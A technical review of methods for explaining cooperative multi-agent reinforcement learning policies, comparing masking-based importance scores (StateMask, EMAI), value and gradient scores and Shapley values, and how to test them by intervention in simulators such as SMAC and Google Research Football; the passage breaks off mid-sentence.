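# Validating explanations of multi-agent reinforcement learning policies through intervention

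## Cooperative policies and what an explanation of them claims

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs that each control, say, a robot, a vehicle or a unit in a game) learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. In cooperative settings, all the agents work for the same reward. Training produces neural networks that choose each agent's actions based on what it sees, but nobody can read a strategy from the networks' weights. Some researchers therefore try to explain a team's behavior after training, for example by identifying the agent that matters most at each moment. Anyone with access to the team can check such an explanation by changing what that agent does, what it sees or the rule it follows, and measuring how well the team then performs.

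### The formal setting

The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, all the agents choose their actions simultaneously, each using only what it observes locally. Each agent then gets a new observation, and the team gets one reward (Amato, 2024, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*).

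Written out, a Dec-POMDP has a set of $n$ agents and a set of states $s$, where a state is the true condition of the environment, which no agent need see in full. Each agent has its own set of actions, and the agents' choices at one step make up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A transition function gives the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the team's reward, and an observation function gives the probability of what each agent sees next. Last come a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The return from step $t$ onwards is

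$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The return is the quantity to track, because a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, as when a pass in football earns nothing until someone scores.

An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after the agent's own history $h_i$ of observations and actions. The joint policy is the set of all the agents' policies, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Each agent therefore chooses its action without consulting the others, and the agents coordinate through their trained policies and what each one observes. Computing the best joint policy exactly is NEXP-complete, which makes it infeasible for all but tiny problems, so practitioners use learned approximations.

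Most cooperative agents learn through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any information, including the full state, all the observations and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent chooses its actions using only its own history.

QMIX is a widely used algorithm of this kind. It learns an action value, an estimate of the return the team can expect if it takes a given joint action now. A table of such values for all joint actions would grow exponentially with the number of agents, so Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split the estimate up. Each agent has a network that gives a value $Q_i$ to each of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these into a team value $Q_{tot}$, under the condition

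$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Rashid and colleagues allow only non-negative weights in the mixing network, so raising one agent's value $Q_i$ can never lower the team's value $Q_{tot}$. If every agent takes the action with its own highest $Q_i$, the joint action therefore also has the highest $Q_{tot}$. The mixing network reads the full state, and the agents use it only during training.

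Amato warns that in the simplest version of the scheme, where the team value is the sum of the $Q_i$, each $Q_i$ is a "utility" and does not estimate any particular expected return. It therefore should not be read as agent $i$'s contribution. For example, adding 5 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 5 from all of agent 2's changes neither the sum nor either agent's choices, but it raises agent 1's apparent contribution by 10 relative to agent 2's.

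### The test environments

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark built on battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each unit on the team has its own agent, which can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six. An agent cannot tell a teammate beyond its sight range from a dead one. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The team earns reward for damage, kills and victory. In the version used in *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022), a kill earns a bonus of 10 and a win earns 200. Maps are named after the armies. On 1c3s5z, one colossus, three stalkers and five zealots face an identical force, and on 27m_vs_30m, 27 marines face 30.

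Policies can win on some SMAC maps without seeing allies or enemies, which matters for anyone who wants to disturb what agents see. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) reports results for policies trained on SMAC with only the agent's identity and the time step number as input. On 1c3s5z, these policies did as well as policies that could see other units. On 27m_vs_30m, they did clearly worse but still won often. SMAC battles start the same way each time and unfold with little randomness, so a policy can do well by memorising a sequence of moves.

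*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduces a physics-based football simulator of the same name. Players run in eight directions, pass, shoot, dribble, sprint and tackle against a rule-based opponent. The plain reward is very sparse, with +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding; an optional version adds up to one further point for carrying the ball towards the opponent's goal. Tests with teams mostly use short drills instead of full matches. In one drill, academy_3_vs_1_with_keeper, every attacker has its own agent, as in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The simulator is random by default but has a deterministic mode, in which the same policies always produce the same match.

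The multi-agent particle environments are much simpler. The agents are dots that move about a plane towards landmarks and collect a reward at every step. In Simple Spread, they have to divide the landmarks among themselves without bumping into one another. Simple Reference adds communication, since each agent depends on its partner to tell it where to go.

### What an explanation can point at

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers in the field have not agreed on how to classify explanations. A practical way to classify explanations for a team is by what they single out.

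Some explanations single out features of the input. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of an observation that most influence the agent's choice. Some researchers make these maps by altering the input and seeing whether the action changes. This is a counterfactual test of a kind, so *MACIE* (2025) is too sweeping when it objects that saliency maps do not answer counterfactual questions. But the test concerns only the agent's choice, and an input can decide what an agent does even when that choice makes no difference to the team.

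Other methods, such as StateMask, identify the time steps on which the final reward most depends. That is often enough for one agent, but with 27 marines, knowing that step 40 was decisive doesn't show which marines were responsible. Agent-level methods give each agent an importance score at each step, and the agent with the highest score is the critical agent. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, EMAI. It is a black-box method, meaning that it needs only the agents' observations and actions, whereas a white-box method also uses the values and gradients inside their networks. Chen and colleagues want these scores in order to find agents that contribute little and to know which agents to attack or correct.

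Other explanations describe the team's joint behaviour. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compresses recorded episodes into a short script. In a StarCraft task with four siege tanks, the script has them keep their distance, spread out, advance, and then destroy the enemies one at a time. Wai and colleagues tested the script by intervention, making the tanks carry it out. The tanks won 93.2% of episodes, against 93.7% under the original policy, but only 19.8% after Wai and colleagues removed the spreading-out moves. However, Wai and colleagues rate the task as low in randomness, and Ellis and colleagues had already found that blind sequences of moves can win such battles. The result shows that the script is good enough to win with, but not whether the policy would stick to the same plan if the enemy did something new.

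In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) explain the order in which a team completes its tasks. They draw a diagram from a recorded episode, with a node for each task, labelled with the agents that did it, and arrows showing the order. If no path connects two tasks, their order is uncertain. They then answer questions about when agents do a task, why they do not, and what they do next. A typical answer is that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can finish task C, and that task B may also need to be complete.

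Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram agrees with the task sequences of its episode, but most of their evidence for the quality of the explanations comes from user studies. With the diagrams, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, against 3.1 with an adapted older method. In a second study, 21 participants predicted the team's behaviour better from the new answers. These are sensible measures of whether people understand an explanation, but they do not show whether the "must" is true. It comes from a comparison of simulated episodes in which agents 2 and 4 finished C, and nobody stopped the team from doing A to see whether they would still finish C.

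### "Agent 3 is critical now"

The same gap opens up with importance scores. Somebody who calls agent 3 critical is not just reporting that it has the ball. The claim is that the return depends on what agent 3 does at this moment: had it acted otherwise, in the same state and beside the same teammates, the team would have ended up with a noticeably different return. In symbols, the effect of agent $i$'s action is

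$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}\right],$$

where $a_i'$ is the substitute action and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for what the teammates do at that step. Afterwards everyone, agent $i$ included, goes back to the trained policy and reacts to whatever has changed. The expectation averages over chance events.

The formula does not specify the substitute action, so people who accept it can still disagree about which agent is critical. Chen and colleagues use a random action. *MAGIC* (2026), a training method, tries several valid alternatives and measures how much they change the teammates' future states. An agent that makes its teammates move elsewhere without hurting the team's performance would therefore count as influential in *MAGIC* but not under this formula. Redundancy also affects the scores. If two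 firefighters wet the same patch of ground, removing either one changes nothing, so each scores zero although the team needed one of them. A low score means that the agent made little difference given what the others were doing.

Watching a recording cannot test a claim of this form, because the recording shows only what happened. In one of Chen and colleagues' football examples, EMAI marks the player carrying the ball, then the one who receives it and passes it on, then the one who shoots and scores. These marks look right because they match the viewer's own idea of football. A rule that marked whoever stood nearest the ball would produce much the same picture, but it would contain no information about the policy.

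More recordings are of limited help. A trained team that always takes its highest-valued action will do the same thing whenever the same history recurs, so a thousand episodes may include no case of agent 3 doing anything else at that point. When the team's actions do vary, they vary with the situation. If agent 3 shoots only once the defence has opened up, shots and goals will be correlated in the data even if the choice of shooter matters little.

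Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, used a simulator to grade four critics. These are networks that learn to predict the team's return, and a training algorithm uses their predictions to work out each agent's credit. In the simulator, eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire on a grid, each with 20 possible actions. The simulator can save any moment, including the state of the random number generator, and rerun the rest of the episode with one agent's action changed and the same random draws behind the fire's spread. Moghaddasi compared the critics' credit with the results of these reruns. The critics predicted returns very well, with $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.95, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 16 times too large, and 20 to 42 times too large at earlier moments with more reruns.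 Each critic also gave credit in cases where all 20 actions led to the same return in every rerun, which made up between 19 and 47 of its 64 cases.

The reason is partly mathematical. Moghaddasi proves that if a function can take any shape, fitting it to the returns of the actions taken does not determine the values of the other actions. Real networks are more constrained, so the question also needed an experiment. The experiment covers one simulator and one type of critic, and its exact ratios probably do not carry over to StarCraft. But there too, a model can predict a team's results closely and be badly wrong about what any one agent's action contributed.

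However, even 256 reruns per action left too much noise to rank one agent's actions from best to worst. Using the same random draws in both runs greatly reduces the variance. In a one-step version of the measurement, the variance was 934 times larger with independent draws. A researcher who cannot save and restore the environment has to average over many whole episodes instead.

### Where to intervene

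The most direct intervention is to replace the action the agent has chosen, usually with a random one, which is called masking. Masking tests whether the return depends on the agent's action at that point, which is what an importance score is meant to measure, and it works on a black-box policy. The substitute can be quite unlike anything the teammates encountered in training, so part of any loss may come from their responding poorly to an unfamiliar action.

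Observation perturbation adds noise to an agent's observations but leaves its policy unchanged. It tests whether someone could harm the team through what the agent observes. The return falls only if the noise changes the agent's action and that change matters to the team. A small drop is therefore hard to interpret. The agent may be unimportant, it may be important but hard to fool, or it may have learned something close to a fixed sequence of moves, as the blind policies on 1c3s5z suggest is possible.

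The researcher can also change the policy itself, for example by training an adversarial policy that makes a compromised agent do the team as much damage as it can, or by applying a patch that corrects the agent's actions in selected situations. Both show how far the result would move in a chosen direction if the agent followed a different rule. Masking cannot show this because it substitutes random actions. A striker who shoots at an open goal is critical, since a random action would probably waste the chance, but there is nothing to patch because the shot was right. A defender standing idle on the far side of the pitch may score close to zero under masking even if one particular run would have won the match, because a random action would rarely produce that run.

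## Scoring how much each agent matters

Masking one marine at one moment and replaying the rest of the battle measures that marine's importance only at that moment. A full explanation needs a score for every agent at every step, or 2,700 scores for 27 marines over 100 steps. Moghaddasi's results were still too noisy to rank actions after 256 reruns of each, and at that rate explaining one battle would take about 690,000 partial battles. Scoring groups would take far more, since there are $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, sets of marines that one could mask at a single step. Chen and colleagues reject direct measurement as too inefficient and instead train networks to identify which agents can safely act at random. Training takes a lot of computation, but producing the scores afterward takes very little.

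### Masking one agent at a time

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, developed the idea for single agents. They leave the trained agent as it is and add a second network, the mask net, which reads the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent's own action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, the environment receives a different action, picked at random. The mask net has to put in these random actions without changing the agent's expected return:

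$$\min_\theta \left| \eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar\pi) \right|$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected return, $\bar\pi$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the same policy with the mask net's random actions mixed in. Cheng and colleagues estimate $\eta(\bar\pi)$ beforehand by averaging the return over 500 episodes.

In the video game Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle goes just after the agent has hit the ball away, so the mask net should learn to mask those steps. As the ball comes back, a random movement would probably lose the point, so the net should learn not to mask the agent's actions. The probability of masking is therefore an inverse measure of importance. The higher it is, the less the return depends on what the agent does.

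The objective has a trivial answer, because a net that never masks leaves the return exactly as it was. Cheng and colleagues rule this out with a constraint,

$$\mathbb{E}[a^e] \ge c,$$

where $a^e$ is the mask net's output and $c$, between 0 and 1, is the minimum share of steps it must mask. In the training algorithm, the constraint becomes a bonus for masking, with a weight $w$. Their supplement gives $w = 0$ for five of the ten games they tested, including StarCraft II. In those games nothing in the training objective penalises a net that never masks, so the scores presumably rely on training having settled somewhere else.

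The absolute value makes the objective hard to optimise, because simply raising the masked agent's return when it is below the original and lowering it when it is above can overshoot repeatedly without settling. Cheng and colleagues limit the size of each update so that, in theory, the gap between the two returns never grows. Across the ten games, the remaining gap averaged 5.17% of the original return, and the largest was 14.98%.

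The absolute value is worth using when the agent plays badly. Suppose the agent makes a mistake at some step, so that a random action would do better on average. A mask net trained only to keep the return high would mask that step, marking it as unimportant. Under the absolute difference, the step counts as critical because masking it changes the return. Cheng and colleagues compared the two objectives on poorly trained agents and found that the absolute difference better identified steps where random actions changed the result. They also acknowledge that opposite effects can cancel out. If masking a good move lowers the return by 0.3 and masking a bad move raises it by 0.3, masking both changes nothing, and the net may mark both as unimportant.

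Cheng and colleagues train a separate mask net for each agent in a team while its teammates follow their usual policies. Each net learns which of its agent's steps matter most. Comparing agents is harder because training doesn't put the nets on a common scale. If one net masks its agent with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.4, the difference may come from how each training run went rather than from the agents' importance.

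### Masking the whole team together

EMAI, Chen and colleagues' method, keeps the random actions but trains all the masks at once. Each member of the trained team gets its own masking agent. The team's policies are fixed, so the team becomes part of the environment, and the masking agents form a second cooperative team in their own Dec-POMDP, each with only two actions.

1. Each team member $i$ receives its observation $o_i$ and chooses an action $a_i$ with its fixed policy.
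2. Masking agent $i$ receives the same observation and chooses $a_i^m$, which is 0 to keep the action and 1 to replace it with a random one.
3. The environment carries out the resulting joint action and gives the team its reward $r_t$.
4. The masking agents together receive $r_t + \beta \sum_i a_{t,i}^m$, which is the team's reward plus a bonus of $\beta$ for each member they masked.
5. The algorithm updates the masking agents' networks.

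The objective has the same form as StateMask's:

$$\min_\theta \left| J(\pi) - J(\pi^\theta) \right|$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the original team, which Chen and colleagues estimate once from 500 runs and then treat as a constant. $J(\pi^\theta)$ is the expected return with the masks applied. The bonus rules out the trivial answer by rewarding masking, whereas StateMask sets a minimum share. Roughly, masking an agent is worthwhile if it reduces the team's return by less than $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ leads to more masking.

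EMAI uses the design of QMIX to choose among 134 million joint masks. Each masking agent has a value $Q_i(o_i, a_i^m)$ for masking and another for not masking. A central network with non-negative weights combines the agents' values into a total, $Q_{tot}$, which estimates the return plus the bonuses. Each masking agent can then choose for itself, as in QMIX. Chen and colleagues note that other ways of combining the values, including a plain sum, would also work.

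The training loss has two parts, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda \mathcal{L}_d$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance. The first is the usual error in Q-learning,

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_t + \beta \sum_i a_{t,i}^m + \gamma \max_{\hat a^m} \hat Q_{tot}(\hat o, \hat a^m) - Q_{tot}(o, a^m)\right)^2\right],$$

in which $\hat o$ and $\hat a^m$ belong to the next step and $\hat Q_{tot}$ comes from an older copy of the network. On its own, this part would teach the masking agents to collect as much reward and bonus as possible. The second part pulls the estimated return, with the bonuses taken out, back towards that of the original team:

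$$\mathcal{L}_d = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(J(\pi) - \sum_t \gamma^t \left(Q_{tot}(o_t, a_t^m) - \beta \sum_i a_{t,i}^m\right)\right)^2\right]$$

This formula could mislead anyone reimplementing EMAI, because it sums $Q_{tot}$ over the steps of an episode, although each $Q_{tot}$ already estimates all the reward still to come. In a ten-step episode with no masking, no discounting and a single reward of 1 at the end, $J(\pi)$ is 1, but an accurate $Q_{tot}$ is 1 at every step, so the sum is 10. Either the sum is shorthand for something else, or the second loss does not quite match the stated objective.

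Once trained, EMAI needs only the agents' current observations to score the whole team. The critical agent is the one with the lowest probability of being masked. EMAI treats the policies as black boxes, but training it still requires an environment where the team can act at random for many episodes. The scores are also unitless. They rank the agents but don't measure how much return depends on each one.

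Joint training matters most when agents can stand in for each other, like the two firefighters wetting the same patch of ground. A mask net for one of them is always trained while the other does its job, so two separate nets would rate both as unimportant. EMAI's masking agents sometimes mask both during training. The fire then spreads and the shared reward drops, so they can learn that one of the two must keep working. They can also learn which agents to mask together. If a footballer's pass is going astray anyway, randomising the teammate who would have received it several steps later reduces the reward little further. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, EMAI identified critical agents better than separate StateMasks did.

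*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), which is unrelated to the training method MAGIC, also gives each agent a mask, but it scores how much each state matters for that agent and does not rank the agents against each other. An agent keeps its action when the mask's output is above 0.5, which is the reverse of StateMask's convention. The masks are trained at the same time as the policies, and the agents share the states they have masked to avoid exploring the same ground twice. Masking therefore helps shape the policies it explains, so the method is no use for explaining a team that is already trained.

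### Reading importance from the team's own networks

Someone with white-box access can skip the masking and look inside the networks that the team already has. Value-based scores use the return that those networks predict. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions for single agents. One takes the predicted value of the current state as its importance. This confuses importance with good prospects, because a team that is certain to win has a high value even if nothing it does now makes any difference. The other version uses the gap

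$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_a[Q(s,a)],$$

which compares the best action with the average one. That is much closer to masking, since it predicts what the agent would lose by acting more or less at random.

In a team trained with QMIX, the natural choice is each agent's own value $Q_i$, and Chen and colleagues use values of this kind as one of their baselines. Amato warns against reading $Q_i$ as an agent's contribution. Using the gap partly addresses this, because a constant added to all of an agent's values cancels out, but gaps still aren't comparable across agents. Halving one agent's values and doubling their weight in the mixing network would halve that agent's gap without changing the team's value.

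The predictions may also be inaccurate. A training algorithm needs values that lead to good actions, and these can be poor estimates of what would happen after a bad one. Moghaddasi's critic networks, for example, gave too much credit to single actions. Cheng and colleagues add that value networks tend to give similar values to neighbouring states, which makes it hard to tell the decisive step from the ones around it.

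Gradient scores are computed from the policy network. The version that Chen and colleagues tested takes the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's chosen action. This gradient measures how sensitive the choice is and needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it does not take the return into account. A marine whose policy is split between two equally good targets could therefore have a larger gradient than one whose policy strongly favours the only move that saves the battle.

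*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a more recent proposal that also does without the return. It scores an agent by how its actions change the options open to its teammates, using only their policies. For example, an agent earns credit if it opens a lock and so gives a teammate a new path. This is useful where nobody can measure success. Where the return can be measured, though, an agent could score well by opening paths the team doesn't need.

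### Sharing out the return with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the return that a group of agents $S$ earns when only its members take part. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right],$$

where $N$ is the whole team of $n$ agents. The bracket is what agent $i$ adds by joining group $S$, and the fraction is a weight. An equivalent description is easier to remember: let the agents join one by one in a random order, note how much the return rises when agent $i$ joins, and average over all the orders.

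The exact calculation needs the return of every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, therefore sample the groups. For each agent, they draw a random group, play one episode with the agent and one without it, and repeat this $M$ times. A team of $n$ agents needs $2Mn$ episodes, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. In Harvest, a game where agents gather apples, this took about ten hours for five agents with $M = 1{,}000$. In a chase with three equally fast predators, the sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average.

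Defining an agent's absence is harder, because most simulators cannot simply remove one. Heuillet and colleagues tried having the absent agent do nothing, act at random, or copy the action of a randomly chosen teammate. In Harvest, where the whole team earned about 450 units, the values with "do nothing" differed from those with random actions by an average of 73.1. Heuillet and colleagues prefer "do nothing" because an agent that acts at random does damage, for instance by stripping a tree so that it stops producing apples. StateMask and EMAI use random actions throughout, so they partly measure how much harm an agent could do by behaving erratically.

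Heuillet and colleagues also checked such a score by removing an agent from the game. One of six agents in Harvest had a Shapley value close to zero and seemed to drift around without picking apples. Without it, the team's total stayed at about 450.

Their values are averages over whole episodes, and they say that Shapley values cannot explain a particular action. This seems too pessimistic if the simulator can save and restore a state, as Moghaddasi's can. One could then run every sampled group from the same state and get Shapley values for that state, although the whole computation would have to be repeated for each new state.

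Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, propose a measure that needs much less computation than exact Shapley values. At each step they copy the environment once per agent, make that agent do nothing in its copy, and record how much the team's reward drops. They then average these drops over time. With 20 agents, the exact Shapley calculation took about two hours for a single step, while the computation for their measure grows only linearly with the number of agents. The two measures correlated strongly in a food-gathering task and a warehouse task. However, the new measure counts only the reward from the current step. A football pass that leads to a goal five steps later would get no credit, so the measure can miss important contributions in games with delayed rewards.

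| Score | What it needs | Cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMask, one per agent | Observations, actions and a simulator | One training run per agent | When one agent can act at random while the others behave normally |
| EMAI | Observations, actions and a simulator | One joint training run | Which agents can act at random together |
| Value-based | The team's value networks | One pass through the networks | The return the networks predict |
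| Gradient | The policy networks and their gradients | One pass forwards and one backwards | How sensitive the choice of action is |
| Shapley, sampled | A simulator and a substitute for absent agents | $2Mn$ episodes | An agent's average contribution across all groups |

### A team with a spare member

These measures can differ widely even when each is calculated correctly, as a small example shows. Suppose a team has four agents, A, B, C and D. It earns a reward of 0.6 if A or B works, and no more if both do. It earns another 0.2 if C works and another 0.2 if D works, so the full team earns 1.0. Assume that an agent that stops working does no damage.

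A simple method is to disable one agent at a time. Without A, B still secures the 0.6, so the team loses nothing and A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. If either C or D is disabled, the team loses 0.2.

An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the agents join in a random order. C and D each add 0.2 whenever they join. A adds 0.6 if it joins before B, which happens half the time, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.3. The Shapley formula gives the same result. A adds 0.6 only to the four groups that lack B: the empty group, C alone, D alone, and C with D. Their weights are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which add up to 1/2, and half of 0.6 is 0.3.

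| Agent | Team's return without it | Loss when it alone stops | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two rankings are opposite, and both are correct. An operator who has to take one robot out for repair should use the losses and choose A or B. The losses don't show how much of the team's return to credit to each robot, because they add up to only 0.4 and leave out the largest part of the job. The Shapley values add up to 1.0 and split the remaining 0.6 equally between the two agents that can earn it. Heuillet and colleagues likewise warn that a Shapley value is not the loss from removing one member.

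Zero therefore means different things in the two columns. Agent A's zero holds only while B is working. Because no agent in this team ever does harm, a Shapley value of zero would mean that the agent added nothing to any group, which is a much better reason to remove it permanently. Neither column shows what the team loses if A and B stop together.

C and D have the same score both ways because their contributions add to the total. When most of a team's work is like this, the measure that needs less computation will track the one that needs more, which may be why Mahjoub and colleagues found such strong correlations. They could not expect correlations as strong in a team with many backup agents.

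Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, find a similar contrast when assigning blame for a team's failure to reach its best possible return. They measure how much the team would gain if some agents switched to better policies. If the return improves only when two agents change together, the one-at-a-time method blames nobody. The Shapley value always divides the whole shortfall among the agents. They show that it is the only method that does so while treating equal contributors equally and basing each agent's blame solely on what that agent adds to each group. But under the Shapley value, an agent can get more blame after switching to a policy that helps the team, with everyone else's policies unchanged. This can't happen with the one-at-a-time method, so someone who wants to use the scores to encourage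 better behaviour may prefer it.

EMAI's objective gives yet another answer. With the bonus $\beta$ set at 0.1 and the example treated as a single step, masking A gains 0.1 and loses nothing. Masking B as well gains another 0.1 but loses 0.6, and masking C or D gains 0.1 but loses 0.2. The best choice is therefore to mask only A or only B. A perfectly trained EMAI would label one of these identical agents unimportant and the other important, at random. This is reasonable for identifying which agents the team can do without at the same time, but it does not indicate a difference between A and B.

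EMAI would not necessarily find this answer, because its central network has non-negative weights. If masking A raises the network's total while B works, it cannot lower that total while B is masked. But in the example, masking A raises the total by 0.1 while B works and lowers it by 0.5 while B is masked. The network must therefore misestimate the total for at least one combination, and which one depends on its training data.

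The plain sum, which Chen and colleagues allow as an alternative, makes the effect easy to calculate. If training tries all combinations of masks equally often, the best fit gives masking A a value of −0.2, the average of 0.1 and −0.5. Masking B also gets −0.2, and masking C or D gets −0.1. No agent is worth masking, and A and B look more important than C and D, as they do under Shapley. If training rarely masks more than one agent at once, masking A or B gets +0.1 and masking C or D gets −0.1, which matches the one-at-a-time ranking. The same method can therefore produce either ranking for the same team, depending on how often training masks several agents at once.

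Experiments on ordinary training suggest that this is a practical problem. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tests agents that each maintain one of four components. When the system needed all four, QMIX's costs matched those of a near-optimal planner. When any one component was enough, QMIX's costs were about 12.5% higher than the planner's, and the plain-sum method's were about 15% higher. Mixing cannot fully explain the gap, since MAPPO, which does not split up the team's value in this way, also had costs about 7% above the planner's. Singh and Rosman (2023), in *The challenge of redundancy on multi-agent value factorisation*, varied the number of superfluous units in a StarCraft battle and found that both QMIX and the plain sum did worse as the number grew. However, all the algorithms did worse with no superfluous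 units than with a few.

Both studies measured team performance, not importance scores. But EMAI's masking agents are also a team trained with this kind of network, and in a large army, many of the units they mask are likely to be interchangeable. None of Chen and colleagues' seven tasks contains a pair of agents known to be substitutes, so their results don't show how EMAI scores such a pair. Training the masks several times from different random starts would be an easy check. If two agents keep swapping places in the ranking, the team probably needs only one of them, and it matters little which.

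## Testing the scores by replacing actions

Anyone with a simulator can test a ranking of agents or time steps, whichever method produced it. The tester replaces the actions of the top-ranked agent, or the actions at the top-ranked steps, with random ones. The trained policy then plays the rest of the episode, and the tester compares the return with the team's normal return. If the ranking is right, the return should change more than it would after randomizing the actions of other agents or at other steps. The explanation's fidelity is how well its scores match these changes.

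Maliha and Hougen use "fidelity" differently, to mean how similarly the agents behave when they share the same masked states. They test critical steps separately, by randomising the actions there and measuring the drop in reward. A large drop is supposed to show that a method found the right steps, yet they also count small drops in MAGIC-MASK's favour, as a sign of robust policies. Since MAGIC-MASK's masks help to shape the policies they explain, the size of the drop cannot show both whether it found the right steps and whether the policies are robust.

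### Replaying the game up to the critical stretch

The procedure behind StateMask's fidelity test comes from *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a method that learns to predict an episode's final reward and identifies the steps on which its predictions depend. It would be simpler to take a recording, change the action at a critical step and work out the new result, but the rest of the recording would no longer apply. If a Pong paddle moves down at step 40 instead of up, the recorded moves from step 41 onwards respond to positions that the game never reaches. Guo and colleagues therefore run the game again:

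1. Record an episode of $T$ steps and score every step with the explanation method.
2. Take the $K$ highest-scoring steps and find the longest unbroken run among them. Its length is $l$.
3. Restart the game and replay the recorded actions up to the beginning of that run.
4. Take random actions for $l$ steps.
5. Hand control back to the policy, which finishes the game from wherever the random actions have left it.
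6. Subtract the original final reward from the new one to get $d$.

If the policy has a memory, it keeps receiving observations during the random steps so that the memory has no gap. Replaying the actions leads back to the same state only if the game is deterministic or the simulator can restore the state of its random number generator, as Moghaddasi's simulator can.

The score for the episode is

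$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{max}},$$

where $d_{max}$ is the largest possible change in reward. Lower is better, because a good explanation finds a short stretch with a large effect. Suppose that randomising 5 steps out of 100 turns a win into a loss, the largest change possible. The score is $\log 0.05 - \log 1$, or about −3.0. If it takes 20 steps to do the same, the score is −1.6. A 5-step run that changes the reward by only a quarter of the maximum also scores −1.6, since 0.05 divided by 0.25 is 0.2. Cheng and colleagues reverse the sign when they test StateMask, so in their charts higher is better.

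The formula is undefined when random actions leave the reward unchanged, because it then takes the logarithm of zero. This must happen often in games that end only in a win or a loss. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a successor to StateMask, avoids this by averaging the change in reward before taking the logarithm. It also replaces the longest run with a window of fixed width, placed where the average importance is highest. This makes comparisons fairer, since two methods with the same $K$ could otherwise randomise runs of very different lengths.

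Both versions randomise actions in only one stretch of each episode, and Guo and colleagues suggest that randomising several stretches would be a better test. For example, if a striker gets two good chances and needs to score only once, randomising the actions during just one of them may not change the result.

### How StateMask did

Cheng and colleagues ran this test on 500 episodes in each of ten games, with $K$ set to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the steps, and repeated it with three random seeds. StateMask had better fidelity than EDGE and two value-based methods in every game and at every setting. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. StateMask also had the best fidelity on four weaker agents, three of which were taken from halfway through training.

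They also tested the low end of the ranking by randomising the actions at the steps the mask net rated unimportant and checking whether the return stayed the same. The gap in return averaged 5.17% but varied widely. It was 0.00% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, 0.40% in StarCraft II and 0.89% in Pong, but 11.02% in the board game Breakthrough and 14.98% in DouDizhu.

The smallest gaps, in CartPole and StarCraft II, are not very impressive, because the net got no bonus for masking in those games and may have masked very little. A gap is hard to interpret without the share of steps that the net masked, and the StateMask paper plots that share for only two games, Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one robot tries to run past another. The fidelity results are somewhat reassuring, because StateMask's rankings also came out best in CartPole and StarCraft II.

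### The relative reward difference

To test rankings of agents, Chen and colleagues borrowed a measure from *AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a method for explaining single agents in security tasks such as disguising malware. At every step of an episode, they randomise the action of whichever agent the explanation ranks highest, while the others follow their policies. They don't need to replay a recording, because the explanation scores the team afresh at each step. The relative reward difference is

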